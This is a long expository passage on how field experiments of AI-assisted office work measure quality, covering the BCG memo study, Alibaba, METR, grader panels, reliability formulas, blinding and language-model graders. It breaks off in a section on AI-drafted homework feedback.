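# How field experiments on AI-assisted work measure whether quality held up

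## What the studies compare and what it means for quality to hold up

A field experiment on AI-assisted work randomly assigns real workers, or their real tasks, to work with or without artificial intelligence and compares the results. Researchers have run such experiments with generative AI (software that produces text or code on request) among consultants, office writers, customer support agents and programmers. Most of them ask how long the work took and how good it was. Time can be measured with a clock, but there is no comparable instrument for quality. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, set nine published results side by side, each as a time figure and a quality figure. In four of them, people with AI were faster and did no worse. But the quality figure was a grade in one study, success at a programming task in another, and elsewhere in the list the share of wrong answers or the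 minutes programmers spent on repairs, so "quality stayed the same" means something different in each case.

### One memo, from assignment to average

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2023 experiment on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which helped design it. About half of the consultants, 373 people, had to write a memo advising the chief executive of an invented company on which of its brands to invest in for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete by itself, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

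Each consultant first writes a similar memo without AI, which gives the researchers a baseline for her ability. The researchers then randomly assign her to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. If she gets GPT-4 alone, she pastes in the material, gets a draft, checks as much of it as she sees fit, edits it and submits the result. That submission is the final deliverable, and timing stops when she hands it in.

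Graders mark the memo's recommendation as correct or wrong by checking it against an answer the designers fixed in advance. Other graders, BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business school students, score how clear, coherent and persuasive the memo is, from 1 to 10. They follow a written rubric and are not told which brand is the right one. The researchers then compare the average scores of each group.

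| Group | Correct recommendation | Average coherence score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with training materials | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

AI raised the memos' coherence scores but made the same memos worse when judged against the answer key. The designers had picked this task because GPT-4 would do badly on it without guidance, so the 60% figure applies to one hard case and one model from 2023. It doesn't show how often consultants using current models go wrong. Even if a better model had raised the first column to 100%, the two columns would still measure different things.

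### What each kind of study can show about cause

Nobody can observe what this consultant would have written without GPT-4, so the study uses the no-AI group for comparison. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be similar in skill, care and everything else, apart from chance differences, and a difference between their averages is evidence of what the AI did. In *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) defines an experiment by this control over who gets the treatment, wherever the study takes place. The comparison also requires that the control group not use a chatbot of its own and that the workers who drop out not differ between groups.

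Field experiments vary in how close they come to ordinary work. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed six things to look at, including who the subjects are, what task they do and what they stand to gain or lose. The memo study used real professionals on a made-up case, which is why Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it a "laboratory-in-the-field" experiment. Set tasks make quality much easier to measure because everybody answers the same question, so graders can use an answer key and compare answers directly. But no client ever acts on the memo, and the consultants know that somebody is watching. In List's model, people under observation give more weight to what the observer will think, so a consultant might check her figures more carefully than usual. She might also check them less carefully, because a wrong answer harms no client, and Lijo points out that low stakes would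 lead even a sensible worker to check little. BCG tried to supply some stakes by tying performance to recognition that counts towards annual bonuses, but we don't know whether being watched or having little at stake had the larger effect.

Other field experiments randomize during ordinary work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some customer service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba an assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agents handled real customers and refunds, and could adopt, change or ignore the drafts. Because only access was randomized, comparing all agents who had access with all who did not gives the effect of offering the tool. Estimating the effect of using it also requires the share of agents who used it. If access raises ratings by one point on average, and only half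 of the agents with access use the tool, then use must have raised those agents' ratings by two points on average, provided that access alone has no effect. For a firm deciding whether to buy the tool, the effect of offering it is usually the relevant one.

An observational study compares work with and without AI where nobody randomized who got it, typically after a company has rolled out a tool. The groups may have differed from the start. Keen workers may adopt the tool first, or people may save it for easy jobs, and either habit can make the tool look better than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the selection bias from voluntary adoption as severe. Researchers can substitute an assumption for the missing randomization. If one team received the tool in March and another in June, they may assume that the two teams would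 otherwise have moved in parallel, and attribute any gap that opens in between to the tool. If a wave of difficult cases hits the first team in April, they will wrongly attribute its effect to the tool. List objects that such methods work when their assumptions hold, but that it is often hard to detect when they fail. However, company records can cover far more work, over far longer periods, than most experiments can.

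Even a flawless experiment only shows what happened with the workers, tasks and AI model it included. Randomization also doesn't ensure that the researchers measured the right thing. *Principles and Guidelines* calls a sound causal estimate of a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### Four things that go by the name of quality

The most common measure is how good the work looks to a reader. Readers can grade any piece of writing this way, even when the task has no right answer, and they do care about clarity. But language models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate, so the grade may rise with no gain in substance. In the memo study, among the memos that recommended the wrong brand, those from the no-AI group averaged 5.3 for coherence, and those from the two AI groups scored about 1.4 and 1.8 points higher after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds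 and baseline scores.

Correctness is a separate matter and takes more work to establish. Someone must have an answer key, check the work against its sources, or test it. An answer key covers only what its designers thought to ask. If a memo names the right brand but misquotes a sales figure in its reasoning, a grader using the key will still mark it correct. The misquoted figure is a subtle error, which a competent reader is likely to miss without going back to the spreadsheet.

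Quality also depends on whether the work serves its purpose. The memo is meant to help a chief executive make a decision, so a correct memo that does not help her has failed. A set task about an invented company cannot test this, but a study of ordinary work sometimes can. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues recorded the ratings customers gave after a chat, from one to five, and whether customers came back with the same issue within three days. Ratings measure how customers felt about the service, while a return visit is an imperfect sign that the chat did not solve the problem. Access to AI raised ratings but had no significant effect on return visits, so whether the study shows an improvement in quality depends on which measure is used.

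The fourth meaning is whether the work causes problems later. For example, somebody may find the misquoted figure only after the company has moved its budget, or a programmer may spend a morning working out what last year's code was meant to do. These problems usually affect people outside the study after it has ended, so researchers seldom record them. In much routine work, output that looks good is probably also correct, fit for its purpose and unlikely to cause problems later, but the memo and the Alibaba chats are reasons not to assume this.

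### Better on average, wrong more often

An average score can rise even as serious errors become more common, and this can happen even when graders catch every error. Suppose 100 consultants at an invented firm each write a memo without AI. Ninety memos are sound and score 6, while 10 are seriously wrong and score 2, so the average is 5.6. Another 100 consultants write the memo with AI. Eighty memos are sound and score 7.5 because they are better written, while 20 are seriously wrong and score 2, so the average is 6.4. The average is 0.8 points higher with AI, although twice as many memos are seriously wrong.

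That favourable case assumed perfect graders. If the graders overlook the errors and score the wrong memos like the sound ones, the averages become 6.0 and 7.5, and the apparent gain nearly doubles.

How much this matters depends on the work. A marketing team that drafts twenty slogans and uses the best one can throw away the bad ones at no cost, and a higher average is good news. For advice that a client will act on, the worst memos may do more damage than all the polish is worth, so the share of seriously wrong work has to appear as a figure of its own. (Counting rare errors reliably also takes far more memos than counting common ones.)

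Average quality can rise even as some workers' quality falls. In the Alibaba experiment, the average rating rose, but among the fifth of agents with the best ratings beforehand, ratings fell and return visits increased. These agents also switched away from a chat for longer and replied more slowly later in it, which Ni and colleagues took as signs that the tool disrupted their routines.

### Why the final deliverable needs the grade

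Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. Doing the job by hand takes ninety minutes. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. A grader who scores the draft gives both analysts the same mark. The grader has to score the final deliverables to find that one client got a clean brief and the other got one with two escaped errors, meaning errors still present at handover.

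Grading AI drafts can overstate or understate the errors in the finished work, because it counts mistakes that a careful worker would have removed and misses any that the worker adds while editing. The comparison is also uneven, since the worker without AI hands in something she has already reread and corrected. For example, in GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional tasks, graders preferred drafts by GPT-5, a model from 2025, to a human expert's own work 39% of the time. This measures the quality of the drafts, but Lijo notes that nobody measured how many errors would remain after an expert had reviewed them.

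He proposes auditing the final deliverables from both groups, using auditors who do not know which work involved AI. A defect is anything the owner of the task would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a made-up citation. He would then subtract the share of defective deliverables without AI from the share with AI. If a wrong recommendation counts as a defect, the difference in the memo study is 40.0% minus 15.5% for the group with training materials, or 24.5 extra wrong memos per hundred.

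### Effect sizes, confidence intervals and "no significant difference"

Studies grade on different scales, so researchers often restate a difference in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the no-AI group, coherence scores had an SD of 2.2 points. The consultants with GPT-4 and training materials scored 1.47 points higher, or about 0.67 SD (1.47 / 2.2). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a memo from the middle of the no-AI group to above roughly three quarters of it.

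SDs make studies comparable only up to a point, because a large effect in SDs can mean either that AI helped a great deal or that the scores varied little to begin with. The other half of the BCG consultants worked on product development tasks, where the same kind of AI access raised the average grade by 1.48 points, nearly the same gain as for the first half on the same ten-point scale. But the SD there was only 0.45, so the gain comes to 3.3 SD, five times as large. One likely reason for the small SD is that each consultant's grade was an average over as many as 18 answers, each scored by three graders, and averaging that many scores reduces the variation.

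Any estimate also depends on who took part and which group they were assigned to. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For the 24.5-point fall in correct recommendations, the published standard error gives a range of roughly 14 to 35 points. Zero is well outside that range, so researchers call the fall statistically significant.

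When the interval includes zero, researchers usually report "no significant difference", which readers tend to mistake for "no difference". As Halsey (2025) reminds fellow biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. The effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small or its data too noisy to detect it.

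A study of programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows why a difference that is not statistically significant may still matter. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. For 230 of the tasks, it also recorded how long developers spent fixing their work after a reviewer had sent it back. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that these repairs took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without. The difference of 5.2 minutes was not significant, with an interval from −0.6 to +12.1. The data are therefore compatible with AI saving about half a minute of repairs per task, and also with AI more than doubling repair time, so the lack of a significant difference is not a good reason to assume that quality held up.

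To show that quality held up, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Medical researchers do this routinely when they test whether a simpler treatment is as good as the standard one. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a 2004 guide for drug studies, defines this margin as the largest difference that is clinically acceptable. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend a version with limits on both sides. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them, any difference is too small to matter. A claim that quality did not fall needs only the limit on the harmful side. If a software manager would accept three extra minutes of repairs per task, METR's result would not show that quality held up by her standard, because its interval extends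 to twelve extra minutes.

Small studies are the most likely to find "no significant difference" because having fewer workers widens the confidence interval. A large enough study can also find a significant difference that no customer would notice. The same caution applies to Alibaba's result on return visits. With so many chats, the interval may well be narrow enough to rule out real harm, but showing that would require comparing the interval with a stated margin.

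## Panels of human graders: writing and business documents

A press release or a plan for a new product has no answer key, so researchers usually judge whether AI made it better or worse by having several people who know the field score it and averaging their scores. Much of the evidence that AI improves office work comes from panels like these.

### How a panel turns a document into a score

Suppose a marketer has written a press release, with or without a chatbot. The researchers first choose graders, usually people who do the same job, since another marketer should know what a usable press release looks like. They then write a rubric. It may have little more than an overall grade from 1 to 7, or it may divide the points finely, with two for spelling and grammar, three for clarity and so on. A fine rubric leaves graders less room to disagree, but it also fixes in advance what counts as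 good, so a fault it doesn't list may not lower the grade.

Each grader then scores a mix of texts from both groups, without seeing names, group labels, or other graders' scores. The texts are mixed because some graders are harsher than others. If a harsh grader marked mostly AI-assisted texts, her low scores would look like an effect of AI. Finally, the researchers average the scores for each document, average the documents within each group, and compare the groups.

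This procedure does not require graders to open the sources. If the press release gives a sales figure, a grader will probably only judge whether it sounds plausible, unless the researchers have given her the correct figure and told her to compare the two.

### How closely graders agree

Two experienced marketers can read the same press release and give it a 4 and a 6. Researchers often express grader agreement as a correlation, r. If r is 1, two graders' scores rise and fall exactly in step. If it is 0, knowing one grader's score does not help to predict the other's. Averaging several graders gives a more dependable score, because their personal quirks partly cancel out. For k graders, the reliability of the average is

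kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which follows from a simple model where each score is the sum of something all graders see in the document and a personal error unrelated to the other graders' errors. With r = 0.4, the shared part makes up 40% of the variance in individual scores (variance is the square of the SD), and personal errors make up the other 60%. Averaging three graders' scores leaves the shared part unchanged but cuts the error variance to a third, from 60 to 20. The shared part is then 40 out of 60, or about 0.67, which matches the formula (1.2 / 1.8). Ten graders would bring the reliability to 0.87, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

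A reliability of 0.67 would be poor for deciding which of two analysts deserves a bonus. It does less harm in an experiment, because researchers average over hundreds of documents and the graders' personal errors favour neither group. Those errors still widen the confidence interval, and they shrink any effect reported in SDs because noisy scores spread more widely. Suppose AI raises the shared part of the score by 0.5 of its own SD. The measured effect would be about 0.32 SD with single graders at r = 0.4 (0.5 × √0.4), and about 0.41 SD with panels of three. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same improvement because one used more graders per document.

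Reliability also doesn't measure whether the graders are right. They share knowledge of the trade, but they may also share a liking for smooth prose. If none of them opens the spreadsheet, they will all miss the same wrong figure and still agree with each other.

### ChatGPT and everyday professional writing

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set the pattern for much of the later research. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5,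 and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for a document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Participants received $10, plus up to $14 that depended on their grades.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher (0.45 SD). In that group, people whose first text had earned a low grade gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had started with a high grade kept it and saved about ten minutes.

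Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each text without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang asked them to treat it as something they had come across at work and gave them an incentive to grade carefully. The correlation between graders was 0.44, which by the formula gives the average of three a reliability of 0.70. The graders also scored writing, content and originality separately, and ChatGPT raised all three by similar amounts. It may have helped equally with each, but the same pattern could come from the halo effect, the tendency of readers who have formed a good opinion of a text to mark it up on everything.

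Participants who used ChatGPT changed little of its text. A third said they had handed in its first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited, but they worked on the text for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and most of them for two minutes or less. Typically they filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence. People who worked longer after pasting did not get better grades, and ChatGPT users as a group scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had included among the texts to be graded. The panel rightly graded final deliverables, but most of those from the ChatGPT group were AI drafts with a few changes.

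Nobody checked facts, because Noy and Zhang chose tasks that did not depend on precise ones. They explain that asking participants to look up one or two facts would have felt artificial, and that checking every assertion in an open-ended research task would have exceeded their budget for graders. These reasons are fair, but the lack of checking limits what the 40% time saving means, since a careful worker would check facts in a real job. Noy told MIT News in 2023 that the speed benefits would be smaller in the real world because people have to check facts and write prompts.

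### Product ideas and analysts' memos

In 2024, 791 Procter & Gamble employees spent a day working on long-standing problems from their own business units. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, such as changes to a product or its packaging, then developed one into a proposal. The best proposals would go before the heads of the units, which gave participants a reason to do well.

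Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored the 550 resulting proposals from 1 to 10. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher, individuals with AI 0.37 SD higher and pairs with AI 0.39 SD higher. The headline result is that one person with AI did as well as two people without it. But Procter & Gamble normally develops products in teams, and pairs with AI scored only 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that AI improved the quality of work done in teams.

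The experts also rated novelty, impact, business potential and feasibility. AI raised the scores for the first three but made no significant difference to feasibility, the criterion closest to whether the idea would work. The experts had to judge even feasibility by reading, because the researchers could not follow the proposals into development. AI also lengthened the proposals of people working alone, from an average of 381 words to about 505, and many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences.

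Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested a wider range of models, 13 in all. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did a task from their own profession, either without AI or with one of the models. Graders with over five years' experience in the field marked the results from 0 to 7. The average grade was 3.32 without AI and 3.91 with it, a gain of 0.34 SD. The gain was 0.82 points on analysis and writing tasks. It was only 0.27 points, and not statistically significant, on tasks that also required other software or long documents, such as drawing up a project schedule in a spreadsheet. However, participants had only a basic chatbot with limited access to tools.

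The time saving is less clear than the headline suggests. Base pay per minute rose by 81%, but average time fell by only 143 seconds, with a standard error of 116. Some people probably finished very fast, which raises average pay per minute much more than it lowers average time. They would also have had the least time to check their work.

Several of Merali's tasks had answers that graders could have marked right or wrong. In one, an online grocer has tested new checkout pages, and the analyst must write a memo recommending one. Of 1,000 visitors to the old page, 12.5% bought something, compared with 14.2% of another 1,000 who saw the first new page. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to +4.7 percentage points, so a memo that calls the new page a proven success is wrong, however well it reads. A grader reading for clear reasoning might miss this error, which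 a grader who knows statistics would notice. Merali reports only a single grade for each submission, so readers can't tell how many memos made the error.

The missing accuracy score also makes Merali's most surprising result hard to interpret. On the analysis and writing tasks, the raw output of the most capable models averaged more than 6 out of 7, while people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people lower good output towards their own level. That may be right, but a panel that did not check figures could also lower a participant's grade for replacing a smooth but wrong sentence with a clumsy but correct one.

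### What a detailed rubric counts

A rubric can force graders to look at substance. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria. The participants had to work out from a short report, a chart and a table what had gone wrong, and propose a remedy. A random half had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. (The participants came from survey panels and the task was invented, so this is further from ordinary work than the Procter & Gamble experiment.)

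Content made up two thirds of the score and writing one third. Six of the ten content points were for the diagnosis and four for the solution. A solution that did not address the root cause got no points. A language model, GPT-5-mini, applied the rubric ten times to each answer, and the researchers averaged the results. Two economics students then regraded a tenth of the answers by hand, and their scores correlated above 0.9 with the model's. Access to AI raised the overall score by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. Content and writing scores both improved, and more people in each group found the root cause.

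These gains are two to three times as large as those in the other experiments. One reason may be that the assistant already had the report, so it could produce a good answer to a simple request. Among participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted a complete AI-written text into their reply.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, also used a points rubric, but theirs scored true and false statements alike. They studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap in 194 pairs. Everybody had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, so the experiment compares two ways of using AI and cannot show whether AI raised or lowered quality. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its department. Half of the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

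Pairs with the protocol scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, and pairs without it scored 15.6. The protocol may not explain all of this large difference. All the pairs without the protocol worked in the morning, and all those with it worked in the afternoon. Many pairs with the protocol could not connect with each other as it required, and only 71 of 97 produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, also tended to give longer documents higher scores, and pairs without the protocol wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for pairs with it. Adjusting for length reduced the gap by a third, from 5.0 points to 3.3. The longer documents may be more thorough or may be padded, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. If they are more thorough, the adjustment removes part of a real difference.

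To discourage generic plans, the rubric gave half a point for each opportunity that a pair described with a specific name, such as a system or a stakeholder. But it did not score accuracy, so a pair could earn the half point by naming a system Gap does not own. Eight trained people regraded a sample, and they did not agree closely with each other (0.47 on a scale where 1 means full agreement). On average, they scored the documents 4.9 points lower than the model did, but like the model, they gave higher scores to the pairs without the protocol.

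On a second task, the scale was too easy. The employees wrote individual replies to concerns about AI, and the model gave 68% of them the maximum of 20 points. Human graders gave the replies in their sample an average of 11.8. When most documents get the top score, better and worse ones look alike, so it means little that the two groups did not differ significantly on that task.

### What the graders knew and what they checked

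| Study | Effect on grades | Who graded | Blind grading | Grader agreement | Check of facts or sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | +0.45 SD | Three professionals per text | Yes | 0.44 | None |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | +0.37 SD (individuals) | More than three experts per proposal, on average | Yes | Not reported | None reported |
| Merali | +0.34 SD | Experienced peers, number not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No separate accuracy score |
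| Cruces and colleagues | +1.24 and +0.83 SD | Language model, with two students regrading 10% | Yes, for the students | Above 0.9 between students and model | Diagnosis compared with the known root cause |
| Farach and colleagues | −5.0 of 22 points (protocol) | Language model, with eight people regrading a sample | Yes, for the people | 0.47 between people | None in the rubric |

Blind grading is the strongest part of this evidence. Graders who dislike AI can't mark down every AI-assisted text if they aren't told which ones those are, although they may still guess. If Merali's graders knew which texts were AI-assisted, their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered the grades.

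The last column is much weaker. Only Cruces and colleagues report separately whether people got the central point right, and their scoring scheme has no separate points for the accuracy of the reply's other statements. None of the five studies reports how many false statements the final deliverables contained. Graders may have noticed some and taken off points, particularly on Merali's data tasks, but readers can't tell from an average grade how often this happened.

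### Do panels reward fluency?

One objection is that these panels measure how well a language model writes, since graders with many documents to read may take fluent prose as a sign of good thinking.

For some documents that hardly matters, because the reader's judgement is the right standard. A delicate email, for example, succeeds if the recipient takes it well. If experienced professionals prefer the AI-assisted version without knowing which one it is, it makes little sense to call it worse. This is a good defence of Noy and Zhang, whose tasks called mainly for clear and persuasive writing. The defence would be stronger if the graders had been the intended readers. A press release has to interest journalists, and a fellow marketer can only estimate whether it will.

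The defence does not cover a proposal that a company may spend money on. For such proposals, the Procter & Gamble researchers argue in *The Cybernetic Teammate* that AI improved the ideas themselves. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not get better scores, and adjusting for typing errors barely changed the results. They also found that AI had already improved the five initial ideas, before anybody worked one out in detail. I find the last argument the most persuasive, but participants had AI for those ideas as well, so better wording could have raised the ideas' scores too. The evidence on length comes from proposals that averaged about 380 words and may not hold for ones of nearly 900. Adjusting for typing errors removes only a small part of what AI does to prose, since a text without them can still be dull or confused.

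The Argentine experiment is better evidence that AI can improve substance, because more participants found the root cause with AI, and better writing can't make a wrong diagnosis right. But the Boston Consulting Group memos were more coherent and less often correct with AI, so a panel's grades can rise whether the substance gets better or worse.

Researchers could directly measure how much graders reward fluent prose. They could take memos that people wrote without AI, have an editor improve the prose without changing any claim or figure, and give the two versions to different graders. Any difference in scores would come from the prose. They could also change one important figure in some memos and see whether the grades fell. If the grades didn't fall, the panel's scores would be no evidence about accuracy.

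Even persuasive documents contain facts, such as the launch date in a press release, and their accuracy needs a separate score. A small sample would give only a rough estimate of how AI affects accuracy. Suppose that 10% of texts written without AI contain a factual error, and 20% of those written with it. If researchers checked 50 texts from each group and found those shares, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +24 percentage points. With 225 from each group, roughly the size of the writing experiment, it would run from about 3 to 17. Checking all 450 texts at half an hour each would take 225 hours, which supports Noy and Zhang's point about their budget. Budget is a weaker reason for large companies to skip the check. By the researchers' own estimate, a workshop on the scale of Procter & Gamble's costs more than a million dollars, and spending half an hour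 on each of its 550 proposals would have taken 275 hours.

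## Whether graders were blind, and language models as graders

Blind grading works only if the graders can't tell who used AI. Even when researchers hide the group labels, graders may be able to tell from the writing. A language model did most of the grading in two of the experiments on office writing. This costs far less than a panel of people, but language models have their own weaknesses as graders.

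### How researchers hide who used AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers remove metadata, shuffle the texts and use graders who have no other part in the study. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the writer's user name, the software she used and the time she submitted the text. People with AI usually finish sooner, so even the submission time is a clue. Shuffling the order guards against graders who become stricter as they get tired. Outsiders make better graders than members of the research team, who may remember which group a writer belonged to or hope for a particular result. (Researchers can blind software maintainers who review code in much the same way.)

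Workers can't be blind, since they can see whether they have a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends stating separately whether the workers, the people running the study, the graders and the analysts were blind. Analysts decide, for example, whether to exclude an unfinished text, and knowing which group it came from could sway them.

Graders may guess from a text's formatting that it was written with AI, because chatbots tend to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Researchers can convert every text to plain type, but this also removes headings that may help a busy reader. They could have one panel score the originals and another score the plain versions, to see how much the effect of AI depends on layout. Length can also be a clue, and researchers can't hide it without rewriting the work. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI wrote proposals about a third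 longer than individuals without it.

### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are bad at telling AI-generated content from human work. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested this ability. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 58% for application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, which are the closest to office documents. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

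Ramos set a demanding standard for "clearly above" chance, because he calculated each confidence interval from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But the interval for two readers is so wide that even this result does not count as better than guessing.

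Experience with chatbots seems to make a large difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to label magazine and newspaper articles, half of them by people and half by AI. On the first 60 articles, four readers who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but they also labelled about 52% of the human articles that way. Five readers who often wrote with language models caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly accused about 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. They looked for words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and paraphrasing the AI text did not fool them. (One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, so skill with one model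 doesn't always carry over to another.)

The AI articles in that test were written entirely by AI, and text that a worker has heavily edited should be harder to spot. But most of the ChatGPT users in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment hardly edited its output. ChatGPT was still new, so their graders had probably read little of its prose, whereas a marketer who grades press releases today may use a chatbot every day. The same blinding procedure may therefore be less effective in a new experiment.

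Readers may also respond to clues that researchers can't identify. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half that detection software would scan their work. Judges comparing pairs of these pieces picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or the other features Tabach measured. This is weak evidence, because all 1,999 comparisons involved the same 21 writers, and one or two natural-sounding writers in the warned group could have produced the result.

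### What suspicion does to a score

Managers can treat a worker differently when they know she used AI. Samuel Meyers and colleagues ran six studies of this effect for a 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly*. In the first, as Dolan reports in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (2026), 392 managers saw a worker's own report of how long she had spent on a social media post, and could either rely on it or pay to verify it. They didn't see the post, only whether detection software had classified it as her own, AI-generated or plagiarised. The estimated probability that a manager relied on the report was 68% if the worker had written the post herself, 24% if a language model had written it, and 11% if she had plagiarised it.

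A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing, and one who verified the report earned $1.00. To maximize her average earnings, a manager would rely on a report only if she thought it at least two thirds likely to be honest ($1.50 × 2/3 = $1.00). Far fewer managers had that much confidence in workers who used AI. They may have had good reason, because somebody who gets a post from a chatbot in seconds has more room to exaggerate her hours. The experiment measures trust in the worker's honesty, so it doesn't show how many points a grader would take off a press release.

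Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott found in 2024 that people who evaluated applications to a non-governmental organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although nobody had told them to (cited in Almog, Lippman and Martin, *When an AI Judges Your Work*, 2026).

Graders could also be biased in favour of work they believe AI produced. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). The survey did not involve grading, but a grader with that attitude might accept a doubtful figure because she believes it came from AI. The direction of the bias may also depend on the workplace. In the studies by Meyers and colleagues, the loss of trust was no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use.

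A simple model shows how much such attitudes could distort an experiment. Suppose a grader takes off a fixed number of points whenever she suspects AI. The bias in the measured effect of AI is then

points taken off × (share of AI-assisted texts she suspects − share of other texts she suspects)

If graders take 0.4 points off text they suspect is AI-written, the inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues would lower the measured effect by only 0.02 points (0.4 × 0.05), because they suspected human and AI text about equally often. The experienced readers would lower it by 0.36 points (0.4 × 0.89), which could hide a real improvement on a seven-point scale.

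### Asking graders to guess

Researchers can estimate the two shares by asking graders which texts they think involved AI. They should ask only after all the scores are in, because the question can make graders suspicious. In a small study in the review by Ramos, women chatted with a partner who was either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, versus 52% for those who didn't.

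Correct guesses about which texts were AI-assisted don't prove that the scores are biased. A grader who believes that AI writes well may guess that the best texts are the AI-assisted ones. If AI did improve the texts, she will be right more often than chance, without recognising the style or changing a score because of it.

Researchers can test whether suspicion of AI use changes scores by randomly labeling a separate set of texts "AI-assisted" or "written without AI", regardless of how each was written. Because the labels are random, any difference in average scores between the two groups, apart from chance, comes from the label. Researchers can then use that difference and the graders' guesses to estimate the bias with the formula above.

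### A blind comparison of feedback on homework

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) combined a field experiment with blind grading in a university machine learning course. Eleven teaching assistants marked homework by 88 students. Written comments were optional, and the assistants seldom had time for them. After an assistant had marked an answer, the software showed her either a draft comment from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, or nothing, depending on random assignment. She could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Access to drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points.

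To compare quality, the researchers matched comments from the two groups in 115 pairs. The comments in each pair concerned the same question, and both students had received the same score. Three experts (two instructors and a head teaching assistant) saw the comments in random order without knowing which group each came from. They also had the question, the marking scheme and the students' answers, so they could check whether a comment was correct.

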